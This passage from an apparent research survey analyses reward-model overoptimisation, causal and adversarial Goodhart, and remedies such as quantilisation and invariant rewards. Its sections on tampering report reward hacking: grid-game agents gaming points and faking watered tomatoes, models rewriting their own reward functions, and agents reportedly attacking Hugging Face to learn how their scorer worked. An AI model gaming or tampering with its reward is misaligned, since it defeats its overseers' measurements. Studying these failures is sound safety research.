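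"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

For best-of-n, the target score peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5. Halving β to 0.1 doubles the peak to 2.5 and moves it to d = 5. By the standard KL formula, reaching the first peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, while reaching the second takes about 200 billion. With 60,000 samples, the target score would be 1.16 for β = 0.2 and 2.16 for β = 0.1, so a designer would get most of the benefit of the smaller β without reaching its peak.

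For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), so it is far more sensitive to β. With α = 1, halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the peak from 1.4 to 5.0 and moves it from 7 nats to about 400. These values of α and β are illustrative, and 400 nats may be well beyond the range where the formula holds.

Larger reward models had a smaller β under both methods, and β changed smoothly enough with size to predict the peak score for a given reward model. A larger policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation because its score was higher to begin with. Its target score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and target was nearly the same. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning were much more similar when compared at the same proxy score than at the same KL divergence, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a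 higher target score.

### What α and β represent

Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients using Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. They measure regressional Goodhart as the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score, which rose roughly in proportion to d. They expect extremal Goodhart to explain most of β, because optimised answers move away from the reward model's training data. On this reading, larger reward models have a smaller β because they are more robust outside those data.

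The normal noise model supports their reading of α. Suppose V has a variance of 1 and is jointly normal with the proxy, with correlation ρ. A policy that reweights answers by an exponential function of their proxy scores raises the average V by 1.41ρd, so α is 1.41ρ and β is zero. Noise lowers α by lowering ρ. When V and the error have equal variances, ρ is 0.71 and α is 1, as in the example above.

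But Gao and colleagues did not test their interpretation, and there are two reasons to doubt it. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, and a straight line in d fitted badly, so the slope they compare with α is not well defined. The target score can also fall without answers from outside the data. Best-of-n only selects answers that the starting policy can produce, and the previous section described a case where best-of-n gets worse because wrong answers have more variable scores than right ones. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure the reward's error separately on ordinary and unusual answers.

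Their experiment also leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what people want, because it defines the target as the large reward model's score.

### What later work revised

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how α and β depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

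√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence.

The limit that K places on the gain holds for any optimisation method. If target values under the starting policy are normal with standard deviation σ, a general inequality for KL divergence implies that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The target score can therefore rise no faster than in proportion to d.

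The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. Aouad and colleagues assume that the values of different answers are independent, so the labels give no information about answers outside the comparisons. The policy can then do no better than choose the best labelled answer relevant to the prompt, and the expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

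They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter model as the target and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average target score. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

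However, log M explained 99.0%, and the difference from √log M was not statistically significant. When labels had no noise, √log M fitted the two larger proxies significantly better. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The evidence is therefore strong that returns to more labels diminish quickly, but weaker that they follow √log M. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M rises by only 40%.

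The theory implies that the permitted KL divergence should grow with log M, so doubling the number of labels, M, justifies only about 0.7 nats more. It explains why the target score, V, rises and reaches a ceiling, but not why it falls. The proxy in the proof is the average target value given the labels, so its predictions are correct on average and optimising harder does not lower V. Actual reward models generalise to unlabelled answers, which can raise the gain above this ceiling or cause the errors that make V fall.

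Their experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so they do not show whether the same law holds when training changes the policy. Aouad and colleagues cite 2024 work by Rafailov and colleagues, who found a rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

### Collecting labels where the policy has gone

If the reward fails because it lacks data on optimised answers, the direct remedy is to label some of those answers. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. They divide a total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model at the start of each. If each round follows the original formula and the distances add up, the final target score is

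d(α − β log d + β log k).

Relabelling therefore adds βd log k. With β = 0.25 and d = 10, four rounds add about 3.5. The formula can't hold for every k, because a designer could then gain without limit by dividing the same distance into more and more rounds.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports an experiment with four rounds of relabelling. A 7-billion-parameter model supplied 1,000 new labels per round, the policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. After one round, the target score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. When each round restarted from the original policy, the score after four rounds stayed positive at high KL divergences for every way of combining the data. Some over-optimisation remained, and improvement slowed after the third round.

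Training each reward model on all the labels collected so far gave the best results. Part of that advantage may come from having 4,000 labels instead of 1,000. But training on only the latest 1,000 labels also greatly improved on the first round, so it matters which answers the labels cover as well as how many there are.

These results support relabelling but do not confirm Gao and colleagues' formula. The slowing improvement is consistent with the formula's log k, which increases by 0.69 in the second round and only 0.29 in the fourth. But the best method restarted the policy each round, whereas the formula assumes each round continues from the last. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the last policy, over-optimised policies did not recover, and their average target score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The assumption that α and β are the same in every round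 evidently failed there.

New labels can also help show what went wrong. If the errors disappear when the designer compares answers of the same length, length was probably spurious. If a more flexible model fitted to the old labels predicts the new ones, the original model was too simple. If it does not, a change in regime becomes more likely, and the designer has to rely on labels from the new region.

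### Reweighting the old labels

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) reuse the old ones in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They treat over-optimisation as a combination of covariate shift and a reward model that cannot represent the true reward exactly. The best approximation then depends on which answers matter most, and these change as the policy changes, so even unlimited labels from the starting policy would not fix the problem.

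They retrain the reward model with more weight on pairs that the current policy is likely to produce. For answers y_w and y_l to a prompt x, the weight is

w = [π(y_w | x) π(y_l | x)] / [π₀(y_w | x) π₀(y_l | x)],

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the starting policy. In the earlier example, a policy that has moved close to C = 2 would give a line close to 1.6 + 0.6(C − 2). At C = 3, where V is 2.1, this line predicts 2.2, whereas the original line predicts 2.5. At C = 10, it still predicts 6.4 instead of 0. Reweighting follows the curve for a short distance but cannot reveal a change in regime that no labelled answer has reached.

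The method also requires the old policy to be able to produce whatever the new one produces. Ackermann and colleagues note that language models formally meet this condition because they give every possible answer some probability. But a finite dataset may contain none of the relevant answers. If the policy has shifted a single normally distributed feature by 2.5 nats, 100,000 weighted pairs carry about as much information as five unweighted ones.

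To keep a few pairs from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001 in their main language-model experiments. This made the correction very mild, since a pair whose probability had increased by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ would count at most about 10% more than before.

They also changed the KL penalty. After retraining the reward model, they penalised distance from the latest policy instead of from the starting one. On a summarisation task, they measured how often a separate reward model, which defined the target, preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary:

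| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the moved KL penalty | 67.5% |
| Moved penalty and reweighting, two stages | 68.6% |
| Moved penalty and reweighting, three stages | 71.7% |

In the two-stage version, reweighting added only 1.1 points to the effect of moving the penalty. This comparison used one random seed, and results in the main experiment varied by two or three points between seeds. Over three seeds of that experiment, the full method reliably beat ordinary PPO, with a win rate of 73.6% to PPO's 62.9%, but the evidence that reweighting caused the improvement is weak.

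### Staying near the starting policy

A designer who can't correct the reward can limit how far the policy moves, usually by adding a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but didn't measurably improve the target score. The penalty had much the same effect as ending training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A KL penalty also offers little protection against heavy-tailed error.

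Quantilisation limits optimisation differently. The designer ranks the starting policy's outputs by proxy score, keeps the top share q, and samples from it in proportion to the outputs' original probabilities. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an exact definition. An output with original probability P is chosen with probability P/q if it scores above the threshold and zero if it scores below. Outputs exactly at the threshold share the remaining probability in proportion to P.

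No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If one answer in 100,000 is disastrous and q is 1%, the chance of choosing a disastrous one is at most one in 1,000, whatever the proxy scores are. *Embedded Agency* says the method is appealing because the designer can trust a group of actions without trusting any particular one. A random apple from a large heap is probably fine even if one is rotten, but a search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one.

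Best-of-n has a similar limit, with n in place of 1/q. For normally distributed proxy scores, the top 1% averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 averages 2.51. Quantilisation therefore achieves a slightly higher average proxy score for the same limit on rare disasters. Both methods select only from answers the policy could already give, so in the example with the curve, neither would select C = 10 if the policy's answers all lie between 0 and 2.

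The guarantee depends on the quality of the starting distribution. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from, and a language model's starting policy may itself give bad answers too often. Limiting optimisation also gives up improvements that the reward would have identified correctly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting optimisation reduces AI agents' performance too much to be worthwhile as a safety measure. This is a judgement about the trade-off, not a measurement, and it would be less convincing where a single bad output could be disastrous.

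### Planning for the worst target a correlation allows

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume that the proxy and target have a correlation of r over the situations a reference policy encounters and the actions it takes. The reference policy could be the starting policy, for example. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower average target value than the reference policy.

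Their remedy penalises the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation. If L is the ratio of the new policy's frequency to the reference policy's, χ² is the average of (L − 1)² under the reference policy. It rises much faster than KL divergence when rare actions become common.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that optimising the proxy with this penalty improves a lower bound on the target. They also tested it on several tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, and in every task, penalising differences in occupancy gave better target values than penalising differences in actions alone. The choice between the two penalties matters for agents that act over many steps, because a small change in actions can lead to very different situations. For a language model that gives a single answer to each of a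 fixed set of prompts, the two measures are the same.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, look for the policy that does best under the worst target consistent with r. Scale both proxy and target to have mean zero and variance 1 under the reference policy, and let g be the gain in average proxy score. The gain in the target is then at least

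rg − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

To see why, we can write the target as r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder uncorrelated with the proxy. Changing the policy raises the average proxy score by g. The rest of the change in policy has size √(χ² − g²), and in the worst case the remainder is lowest where the policy has moved.

Quantilisation shows what this bound implies. Suppose the proxy scores are normal and r is 0.9. The table compares the target gain if proxy and target are jointly normal with the gain that the correlation alone guarantees, both in standard deviations:

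| Share kept | Proxy gain | Target gain if jointly normal | Guaranteed target gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 1.26 | 0.64 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.58 | 0.52 |
| Top 5% | 2.06 | 1.86 | 0.18 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 2.40 | −1.78 |

A correlation of 0.9 is thus compatible with the target averaging 1.78 standard deviations below normal among the top 1% of answers. One answer in 100 has little effect on the overall correlation, however inaccurate its reward is. A high correlation on ordinary data is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe to optimise hard.

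Liu, Sun and Zheng compared their method with that of Laidlaw and colleagues on five tasks, including traffic control, pandemic policy and language-model training. The policies trained with the new method did better under worst-case targets and remained competitive on the true one. The worst-case advantage is partly expected, since the method trains for worst-case performance. Liu, Sun and Zheng also developed a version that assumes the target is a weighted sum of known features. It did best against worst-case targets built from those features, but did less well when the evaluation included features missing from training.

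Like invariance, the guarantee doesn't cover situations the reference policy never reaches. The correlation doesn't restrict the target there, so the target could be arbitrarily bad. Liu, Sun and Zheng therefore prove their bound only for policies that stay within the reference policy's support. In practice, they estimate L with a neural network, and when this network had too little training, policies still entered situations the reference policy had not covered. Their evaluation excludes those trajectories and reports separately how often they occurred.

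They suggest combining their method with a better proxy, but using an invariant reward as that proxy would create a conflict. The bound depends on how well a reward fits ordinary data, and invariance gives up some of that fit to protect against manipulation. In the earlier two-feature example, the reward that used both readings had a correlation of 0.91 with V, compared with 0.71 for the invariant reward. When the top 20% is kept, the guaranteed gain is 0.69 with both readings and zero with the invariant reward.

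## Checking for interventions on causes and measurements (causal Goodhart)

In the two-feature example, the invariant reward still selected good answers when the optimiser set S at random, but the reward that used both readings did not. Setting S is an intervention, and invariance helps more against interventions than against noise or extrapolation. How much it helps depends on which variable is set.

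### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant draw three causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and the regulator sets one variable.

In a shared cause intervention, a variable Z causes both the target and the proxy, and the regulator sets Z. Their example is a teacher whose students take two tests with correlated scores. The teacher trains general test-taking skill, which helps with both. The remaining relation between the scores then comes from other factors, so one score probably predicts the other less well.

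Setting a shared cause of the target V and the proxy U can improve V and still make U useless for later selection. Suppose V and U each equal Z plus an independent error, and Z and both errors have variance 1. The correlation between V and U is 0.5. If the teacher brings every student to Z = 2, the average V rises from 0 to 2, but the correlation falls to zero. Choosing the best of 100 students by U would have gained 1.77 points of V before the training, but gains nothing afterwards. The old forecast of V, U/2, is also too low, averaging 1 when V averages 2.

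In an intermediary intervention, the target causes a middle variable, which causes the proxy, and the regulator sets the middle variable. This raises the proxy but need not change the target. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports an example from Boat Race, a small grid game. The agent should complete laps of a track, and it earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Laps cause crossings, and crossings cause points. After reinforcement learning, language models with 7 and 14 billion parameters stepped back and forth over a single arrow tile. Their points rose to about 22, but a hidden score for completing laps ended near zero, compared with a maximum of about 50.

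In metric manipulation, the regulator sets the proxy itself, as when a teacher changes students' grades. The way the target and the proxy were connected before makes no difference. If the teacher changes only some of the grades, the grades become a less useful measure of learning, but not a useless one.

A mistaken belief about causes leads to causal Goodhart only when someone intervenes based on it. Suppose a university believes that a practice test prepares applicants for the final exam, when both results only reflect ability. Choosing applicants by practice score still works if their abilities vary. Among applicants of equal ability, the practice score carries no information, and Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to extremal Goodhart because the regime has changed. If the university instead drilled its applicants on the practice test, the same belief would lead to causal Goodhart. Manheim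 and Garrabrant also consider a regulator who overlooks a step between target and proxy, which adds noise, or an extra cause of either one, which can add noise or, if its influence is nonlinear, produce extremal effects. All these errors are regressional or extremal as long as the regulator only selects.

### Selecting high scores and producing them

Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart is to sample cases that already have high proxy scores instead of producing such cases. If the failure disappears, it was causal. For example, a school could compare students it coached to a score of 80 with students who scored 80 without help. The test needs enough natural high scorers. If the starting policy never reaches the scores that training produces, the designer can't use this test to tell causal from extremal Goodhart.

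Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments, but one of their comparisons comes close to Garrabrant's test. At the same proxy score, reinforcement learning at first gave a lower target score than best-of-n, which only selects, as expected under causal Goodhart. But the two methods otherwise gave similar results on this comparison, so causal Goodhart probably explains little of the decline Gao and colleagues measured.

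Whether training counts as selection or intervention depends on what it does to answers with equal scores. Training that reached the optimal policy under a KL penalty would be pure selection, because that policy reweights the answers to a prompt by their scores alone and so keeps the same mix of good and bad answers at any given score.

Training changes weights that all answers share, so rewarding a long answer to one prompt can lengthen the answers to others. Suppose that, before training, 90% of 500-word answers needed their length and 10% were padded. Selecting from these answers by length alone would preserve that mix, but training can change it. If padding is easier to learn than finding more to say, only 30% of 500-word answers might need their length after training. A designer can check for such a change by asking people whether equally long answers from before and after training need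 their length.

An agent's actions in a wider environment are interventions, however the designer trained it, so the agent itself can make a causal mistake. Ashton, a computer scientist at University College London, built a simple example where a reinforcement learning agent may try to influence a variable that correlates with its objective but doesn't reliably cause it. An off-policy method, which can learn from behaviour other than that of its current policy, made this mistake, while an on-policy method, which learns from what its current policy does, did not.

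However, on-policy learning does not protect the designer's target. If padding raises a flawed reward, an agent that learns to pad is right about what causes its reward, and the mistake is in the reward itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates a correlation among recorded outcomes from the consequences of following a policy, and argues that a proxy needs to be validated under the interventions it will guide.

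### When the correlate varied, and when it did not

Invariance works when the proxy relied on a correlate that does not cause the target, and that correlate varied independently of the target somewhere in the training data. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) offers an example from programming. Careful development produces both good code and unit tests, the small checks that programmers write alongside their code, so the tests correlate with good code without causing it. But a language model can write passing tests without the same care.

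Suppose in one collection of programs, 90% of those with many tests work, compared with 50% of the others. In a second collection, somebody has added automatically generated tests to a random half of the programs, and 70% of the programs in each half work. The relation between tests and quality differs between the collections, so invariant training would penalise a reward that counts tests. An agent would then gain nothing by writing empty tests. A designer who had only programs like those in the first collection would see a stable relation and keep the test count in the reward.

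An invariance check can also miss an intervention that is absent from the training data. Suppose a student's test score equals learning plus coaching, both in points, and no school in the training data coaches its students. The score then predicts learning equally well in all of those schools, so it passes the check. If a school later provides 10 points of coaching, its students' scores rise by 10 but their learning doesn't change.

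Subtracting the points that coaching adds corrects the proxy, as long as the designer observes those points. If the school records only hours of coaching, the designer also has to know how many points an hour adds. The designer can't estimate this from schools without coaching, but could do so with an experiment that coaches some students and measures their learning separately.

The correction must also preserve the points that come from real learning. Suppose the lessons raise the score by 13 points, 10 from exam technique and 3 from learning. Subtracting the 10 points of technique correctly leaves 3. A reward that was counterfactually invariant to the lessons themselves would also ignore those 3 points, because they would vanish without the lessons.

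*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt) makes a similar distinction between the causal routes by which an agent's actions have effects. It calls some parts of the environment delicate, meaning that an agent should not use them as a means to an end, and trains the agent only on effects that don't pass through those parts. With this objective, a system that recommends articles could get credit for finding ones a reader likes, but not for changing what the reader likes. The designer still has to specify which parts are delicate.

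Subtracting coaching does not help if somebody rewrites the score:

| Case | Learning | Coaching | Recorded score | Score minus coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coaching | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 points of coaching | 60 | 10 | 70 | 60 |
| Somebody changes the score to 90 | 60 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

No other function of the score alone would help. After the change, a student who learned 60 points' worth has the same recorded score as one who learned 90, so any function of the score gives both the same value. Only a constant function is unaffected by rewriting the score. To tell the students apart, the designer needs a second source of information, such as a supervised retest.

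Invariance also fails when an action changes how a feature produces the target. Suppose an hour of homework adds two points of learning in every school in the data. Homework causes learning, so a reward for hours of homework should pass the check. But if schools respond by setting exercises that students can copy from each other, an extra hour may add nothing. This is an intervention on the target itself, and the invariance described by Peters and colleagues does not cover such interventions.

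### How much causal knowledge robustness requires

A more ambitious designer might want a reward that accurately predicts the target after any intervention, making full use of every feature that is still reliable. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove how much causal knowledge this adaptation requires in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

In this setting, the agent makes one decision, knows which intervention has taken place and cannot retrain. Its regret is the best achievable average outcome minus its own average outcome. The interventions are local, meaning each changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as setting it to a constant or adding 3. A mixture applies several local interventions, each with a stated probability.

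Richens and Everitt show that if the agent decides optimally under every such mixture, its decisions determine a causal model of everything that influences the outcome, including the direction of the arrows and the probabilities. This holds for almost all decision problems in the class they study, except those with finely tuned probabilities. If the agent has a small regret, its decisions determine an approximate model, and the bound on the error grows in proportion to the regret. Conversely, they prove that an accurate causal model is enough to decide well after these interventions.

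The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the best decision changes. For example, suppose an agent must guess whether an unseen answer is correct. With probability q, somebody forces the writer to check the sources, and otherwise somebody makes the answer wrong. If checked answers are correct 80% of the time, the answer is correct with probability 0.8q, so an optimal agent starts guessing "correct" once q exceeds 0.625. An observer who sees this switch can divide 0.5 by 0.625 to learn that forced checking makes an answer correct 80% of the time. With enough switches of this kind, the observer can recover the whole model.

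Estimating V from the features of an answer is a decision problem of this type, because the estimate does not alter the answer. The theorem therefore limits what preference data can show. Ratings of existing answers can show that length and quality are correlated, but in general they can't show whether one causes the other. Richens and Everitt write that adapting to new data contains a hidden causal discovery problem, which generally requires interventions or further assumptions to solve.

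Designing an invariant reward takes less knowledge because the reward does not adapt. To choose C/2 in the two-feature example, the designer only had to know that somebody might set S and that the relation between C and V would hold. This choice causes regret whenever S is sound, since the winner is then worth 0.52 less than it could be. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer interventions would still have some causal knowledge, though less than a full model, so their result does not prove that every useful invariant reward requires a complete causal model. It does rule out a reward that is accurate after every local intervention unless the designer has enough information to identify the causal structure.

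The theorems do not cover decisions that influence the outcome by changing the environment, as a trained agent's decisions usually do. Richens and Everitt expect the results to extend to such decisions, and according to the title of a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), they hold "even under mediation". Richens and Everitt also note that selection biases are not naturally interventions, so their theorems apply more directly to causal Goodhart than to best-of-n sampling.

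### Tampering with the reward

An agent with access to the process that computes its reward can carry out metric manipulation by itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses this problem with causal influence diagrams. These extend ordinary causal diagrams by using squares for the agent's decisions and diamonds for its rewards, with circles for all other variables. Solid arrows show causes, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides.

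An agent can gain reward by influencing a variable only if the diagram has a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions, through that variable, to a reward. The absence of such a path therefore rules out an incentive to influence the variable. Finding a path doesn't establish that incentive, because an arrow only means that one variable may depend on another.

In their main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and the designer wants diamonds in a goal area. The reward function has one setting for rocks and one for diamonds, and at first these settings wrongly reward rocks. They become correct if the agent visits a user, but the agent can also flip each setting by standing on a particular tile. An ordinary agent gets the most reward by making both settings positive and then collecting both rocks and diamonds. In the diagram, the agent's decision affects the reward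 along two paths: the intended one through the positions of the objects, and a second through the settings. Making the reward invariant to the colour or size of the diamonds would not remove the second path.

One remedy is for the agent to evaluate every imagined future with its current reward function, so that changing the settings earns nothing directly. But the agent's later decisions will follow whatever settings it has by then, and an agent that plans for this may protect its current ones. In the example, such an agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. If the agent plans as though its current settings would govern all its future decisions, it has no reason to avoid the user or change the settings, and it gathers diamonds. This result assumes that the settings affect the environment only through the agent's own actions, and that the reward depends only on the state of the environment.

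Another remedy is for the agent to treat the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed, unknown reward function. The agent can't change that function, so influencing the feedback helps it only if the feedback becomes more informative. This could still be a problem if the agent interrogated the user forcefully to get information. The method also relies on the designer's account of how feedback arises. If the designer assumes that the user is always rational, the agent will misinterpret feedback that it has corrupted.

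Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that estimates which reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. The agent can learn this estimate only if the feedback process works the same way under its actual policy as it would under the safe one. This is an invariance assumption about the feedback process rather than the features that earn reward.

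An agent can also corrupt the information that reaches the reward function without changing the function itself. In a second version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view. Everitt and colleagues analyse a remedy Hibbard proposed in 2012, which rewards the agent according to its beliefs about the world, in this case about where the diamonds are. An agent that predicts its future observations well has reason to keep track of the real diamonds, because the fake ones can later disappear. The remedy works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal the truth.

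Everitt and colleagues also show that a reward based on the full history of actions and observations could be given only for the one course of action that completes the task, but a designer who could write such a reward would hardly need to train an agent.

These remedies change what the agent can gain or which channel supplies its feedback, but they do not determine which features of an answer should be rewarded. An agent with no incentive to alter its reward model will still pad its answers if the model rewards length. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that specifying a good reward remains an open problem. Their results are also arguments about idealised agents, and the researchers list tests of practical algorithms as a next step.

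Çağatan and Zhao tested language models on a similar grid game, in which an agent should water tomatoes but can use a bucket to make every tomato look watered. Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the observed reward and 3.41 on a hidden reward based on actual watering. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. The gap between GPT-5-mini's two rewards is consistent with the model exploiting its observations, but it is weak evidence that the model was pursuing a higher score, because the prompts described neither the goal nor the rewards.

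### Adding tampering to the training data

A defender of invariant rewards can reply that tampering is just another environment. If the training data include cases where somebody interfered with the measurement, the relation between measurement and target will vary, and invariant training will detect that variation.

This works if the interference leaves another feature unaffected. Suppose a designer has somebody rewrite the test scores in some schools, and measures every student's learning with a separate exam. The scores now predict learning in only some schools, so invariant training changes the reward from (C + 4S)/6 to C/2, which relies on coursework because it still predicts learning in all of them. If the score is the only feature, the only invariant reward is a constant, and training shows that the score is unreliable without providing a replacement.

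A log of changes to the scores would let the designer keep more of the information, because the reward could use every score that nobody has changed and ignore the rest. But an agent that can alter the log can make a changed score look untouched. The designer could add an environment in which the log is false, but would then need another record to show when it is false. Eventually the designer needs a record that the agent can't alter, and training can't create one.

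The designer also has to anticipate the ways a model might tamper with its reward. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), who trained language models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to exploit. The models sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward functions without being trained to. This happened in less than 1% of cases in new environments, but neither retraining the models on behaviour without exploits nor training them to be harmless eliminated it.

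The experiment used an artificial training series and did not involve an invariant reward, so it is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that correcting some exploits may not prevent others. Ward, Everitt and colleagues distinguish reward hacking, where a flawed objective lets a system get a high reward without doing the intended task, from misgeneralisation, where a system extrapolates possibly correct feedback in an unintended way. Adding tampering cases can correct the feedback, but the policy may still extrapolate it wrongly.

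Everitt and colleagues point out that a reward function can't penalise an agent that has already replaced it, and this holds even if the function recognises every kind of tampering. The penalty has to count before the agent acts, which it does if the agent evaluates its plans with its current reward function. Training on tampering cases could therefore make this kind of planning more effective, but it isn't a substitute for it.

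## Checking for agents that respond to the reward (adversarial Goodhart)

An agent that never tampers with its reward can still choose its outputs with that reward in mind. In adversarial Goodhart, the designer fixes the reward, and an agent that has learned what it is then changes the data to serve its own goal.

In the two-feature example, the winner among 100 candidates had an average V of 0.53 when the optimiser set S at random. Suppose instead an agent can see V, can set S to anything, and wants the worst candidate to win. It gives that candidate a very large S, and the winner's V then averages −2.51 under the reward (C + 4S)/6, but still averages 1.77 under the invariant reward C/2. Invariance therefore raises the winner's average V more against this agent than against random manipulation, as long as the agent can change only S.

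### Campbell's law and the cobra effect

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial variant by whether the regulator offers the agent an incentive. In adversarial misalignment, the regulator offers none, and the agent acts on a goal W that it already has. They connect this case with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures".

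In their model, the agent favours states where W × X is large. For example, V and X could be independent and normal with variance 1, and W could be +1 in half of all states and −1 in the other half, regardless of V and X. The agent can see X and removes every state in which W × X is negative. This doesn't change the distributions of U and V, and half of the remaining states still have W = +1. The regulator then keeps the state with the highest U out of 100. On average, that state has a U of 3.55 and a V of 1.77, the same as without the agent, but it has W = +1 about 99% of the time.

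The regulator would notice nothing in the scores. It loses nothing in this example because W has no bearing on V, but it would lose if the states the agent prefers were worse. The agent acts only through the error X, so making the reward invariant to a feature prevents this only if that feature produced the error.

The cobra effect involves an incentive. It is named after a story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In the formal version, the incentive adds the proxy U to the agent's original goal. The agent may then change a cause of the proxy that the regulator had treated as fixed, as the breeders did. It may also just select for a high proxy value, as a school paid by its average test score does when it turns away weak applicants.

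Data collected before agents know about a reward cannot include their response to it. The cobra bounty would therefore probably have passed an invariance check, because nobody had a reason to breed cobras before the bounty existed. Test scores would also pass if the data came from schools that do not yet coach their students.

It is less obvious that a language model in training counts as an agent with its own goal, since it can learn to produce padding and stock phrases without one. Gao and colleagues did not expect their 2022 results to capture adversarial Goodhart, because they judged their models too weak to manipulate a proxy, and they warned that their scaling laws might break down once models could. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, apparently to learn how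 their scorer worked. This incident makes the 2022 judgement a poor guide to current systems, though it does not establish that the agents had a lasting goal of their own.

### Choosing among outputs with the same score

An invariant reward depends only on certain features F, so it gives the same score to every output that shares them. Let A(f) be the set of outputs with features f. An agent that wants both a high reward and its own goal W can find the f with the highest reward, then choose the output in A(f) that is best for W without lowering its reward. The designer expected V to equal its average over A(f) in the training data, but the agent's output may have the lowest V in the set. The designer is safe only if V is constant across A(f).

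Under the reward C/2, an agent that can see V can lower it without lowering its reward. Answers with C = 3 all receive a reward of 1.5, and their V averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. If the agent picks the answer with the lowest V out of 100 of these, the V of its pick averages about −0.27.

Dropping a feature enlarges these sets. Among answers that share both C and S, the standard deviation of V is 0.41, so the worst of 100 answers falls about 1.02 below the forecast, compared with 1.77 when the answers share only C. An invariant reward that ignores S therefore gives the agent more freedom to do harm if the agent cannot fake S, but a reward that uses S is worse if the agent can fake it, as the average of −2.51 showed.

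In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute the same weakness to compression. A reward reduces many human concerns to one number, so a flawed reward may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. They distinguish exploiting surface features, such as length, from taking shortcuts that leave the scored features intact. Invariance can remove the surface features from the reward, but it does nothing about a shortcut that matches a valid solution on every feature the reward uses. They present the compression account as a hypothesis that organises known cases, and those cases do not test it.

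The condition that V is constant sometimes holds in practice. If a designer wants only the right number from an arithmetic question, a reward that checks the number leaves nothing to exploit. If the designer also wants honest working, two answers with the same number can still differ in V.

The argument shows that invariance cannot suffice against every agent, but not that it will fail against a particular one. For it to fail, the agent must be able to distinguish outputs that the reward treats as the same, and to produce the ones it prefers. Its goal must also conflict with the designer's. If W is unrelated to V among outputs with the same features, choosing by W keeps the average V at the designer's forecast.

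### When a proxy leaves no room for exploitation

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies are safe however the policy changes. Write J_U for a policy's average total proxy reward and J_V for its average total target value. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

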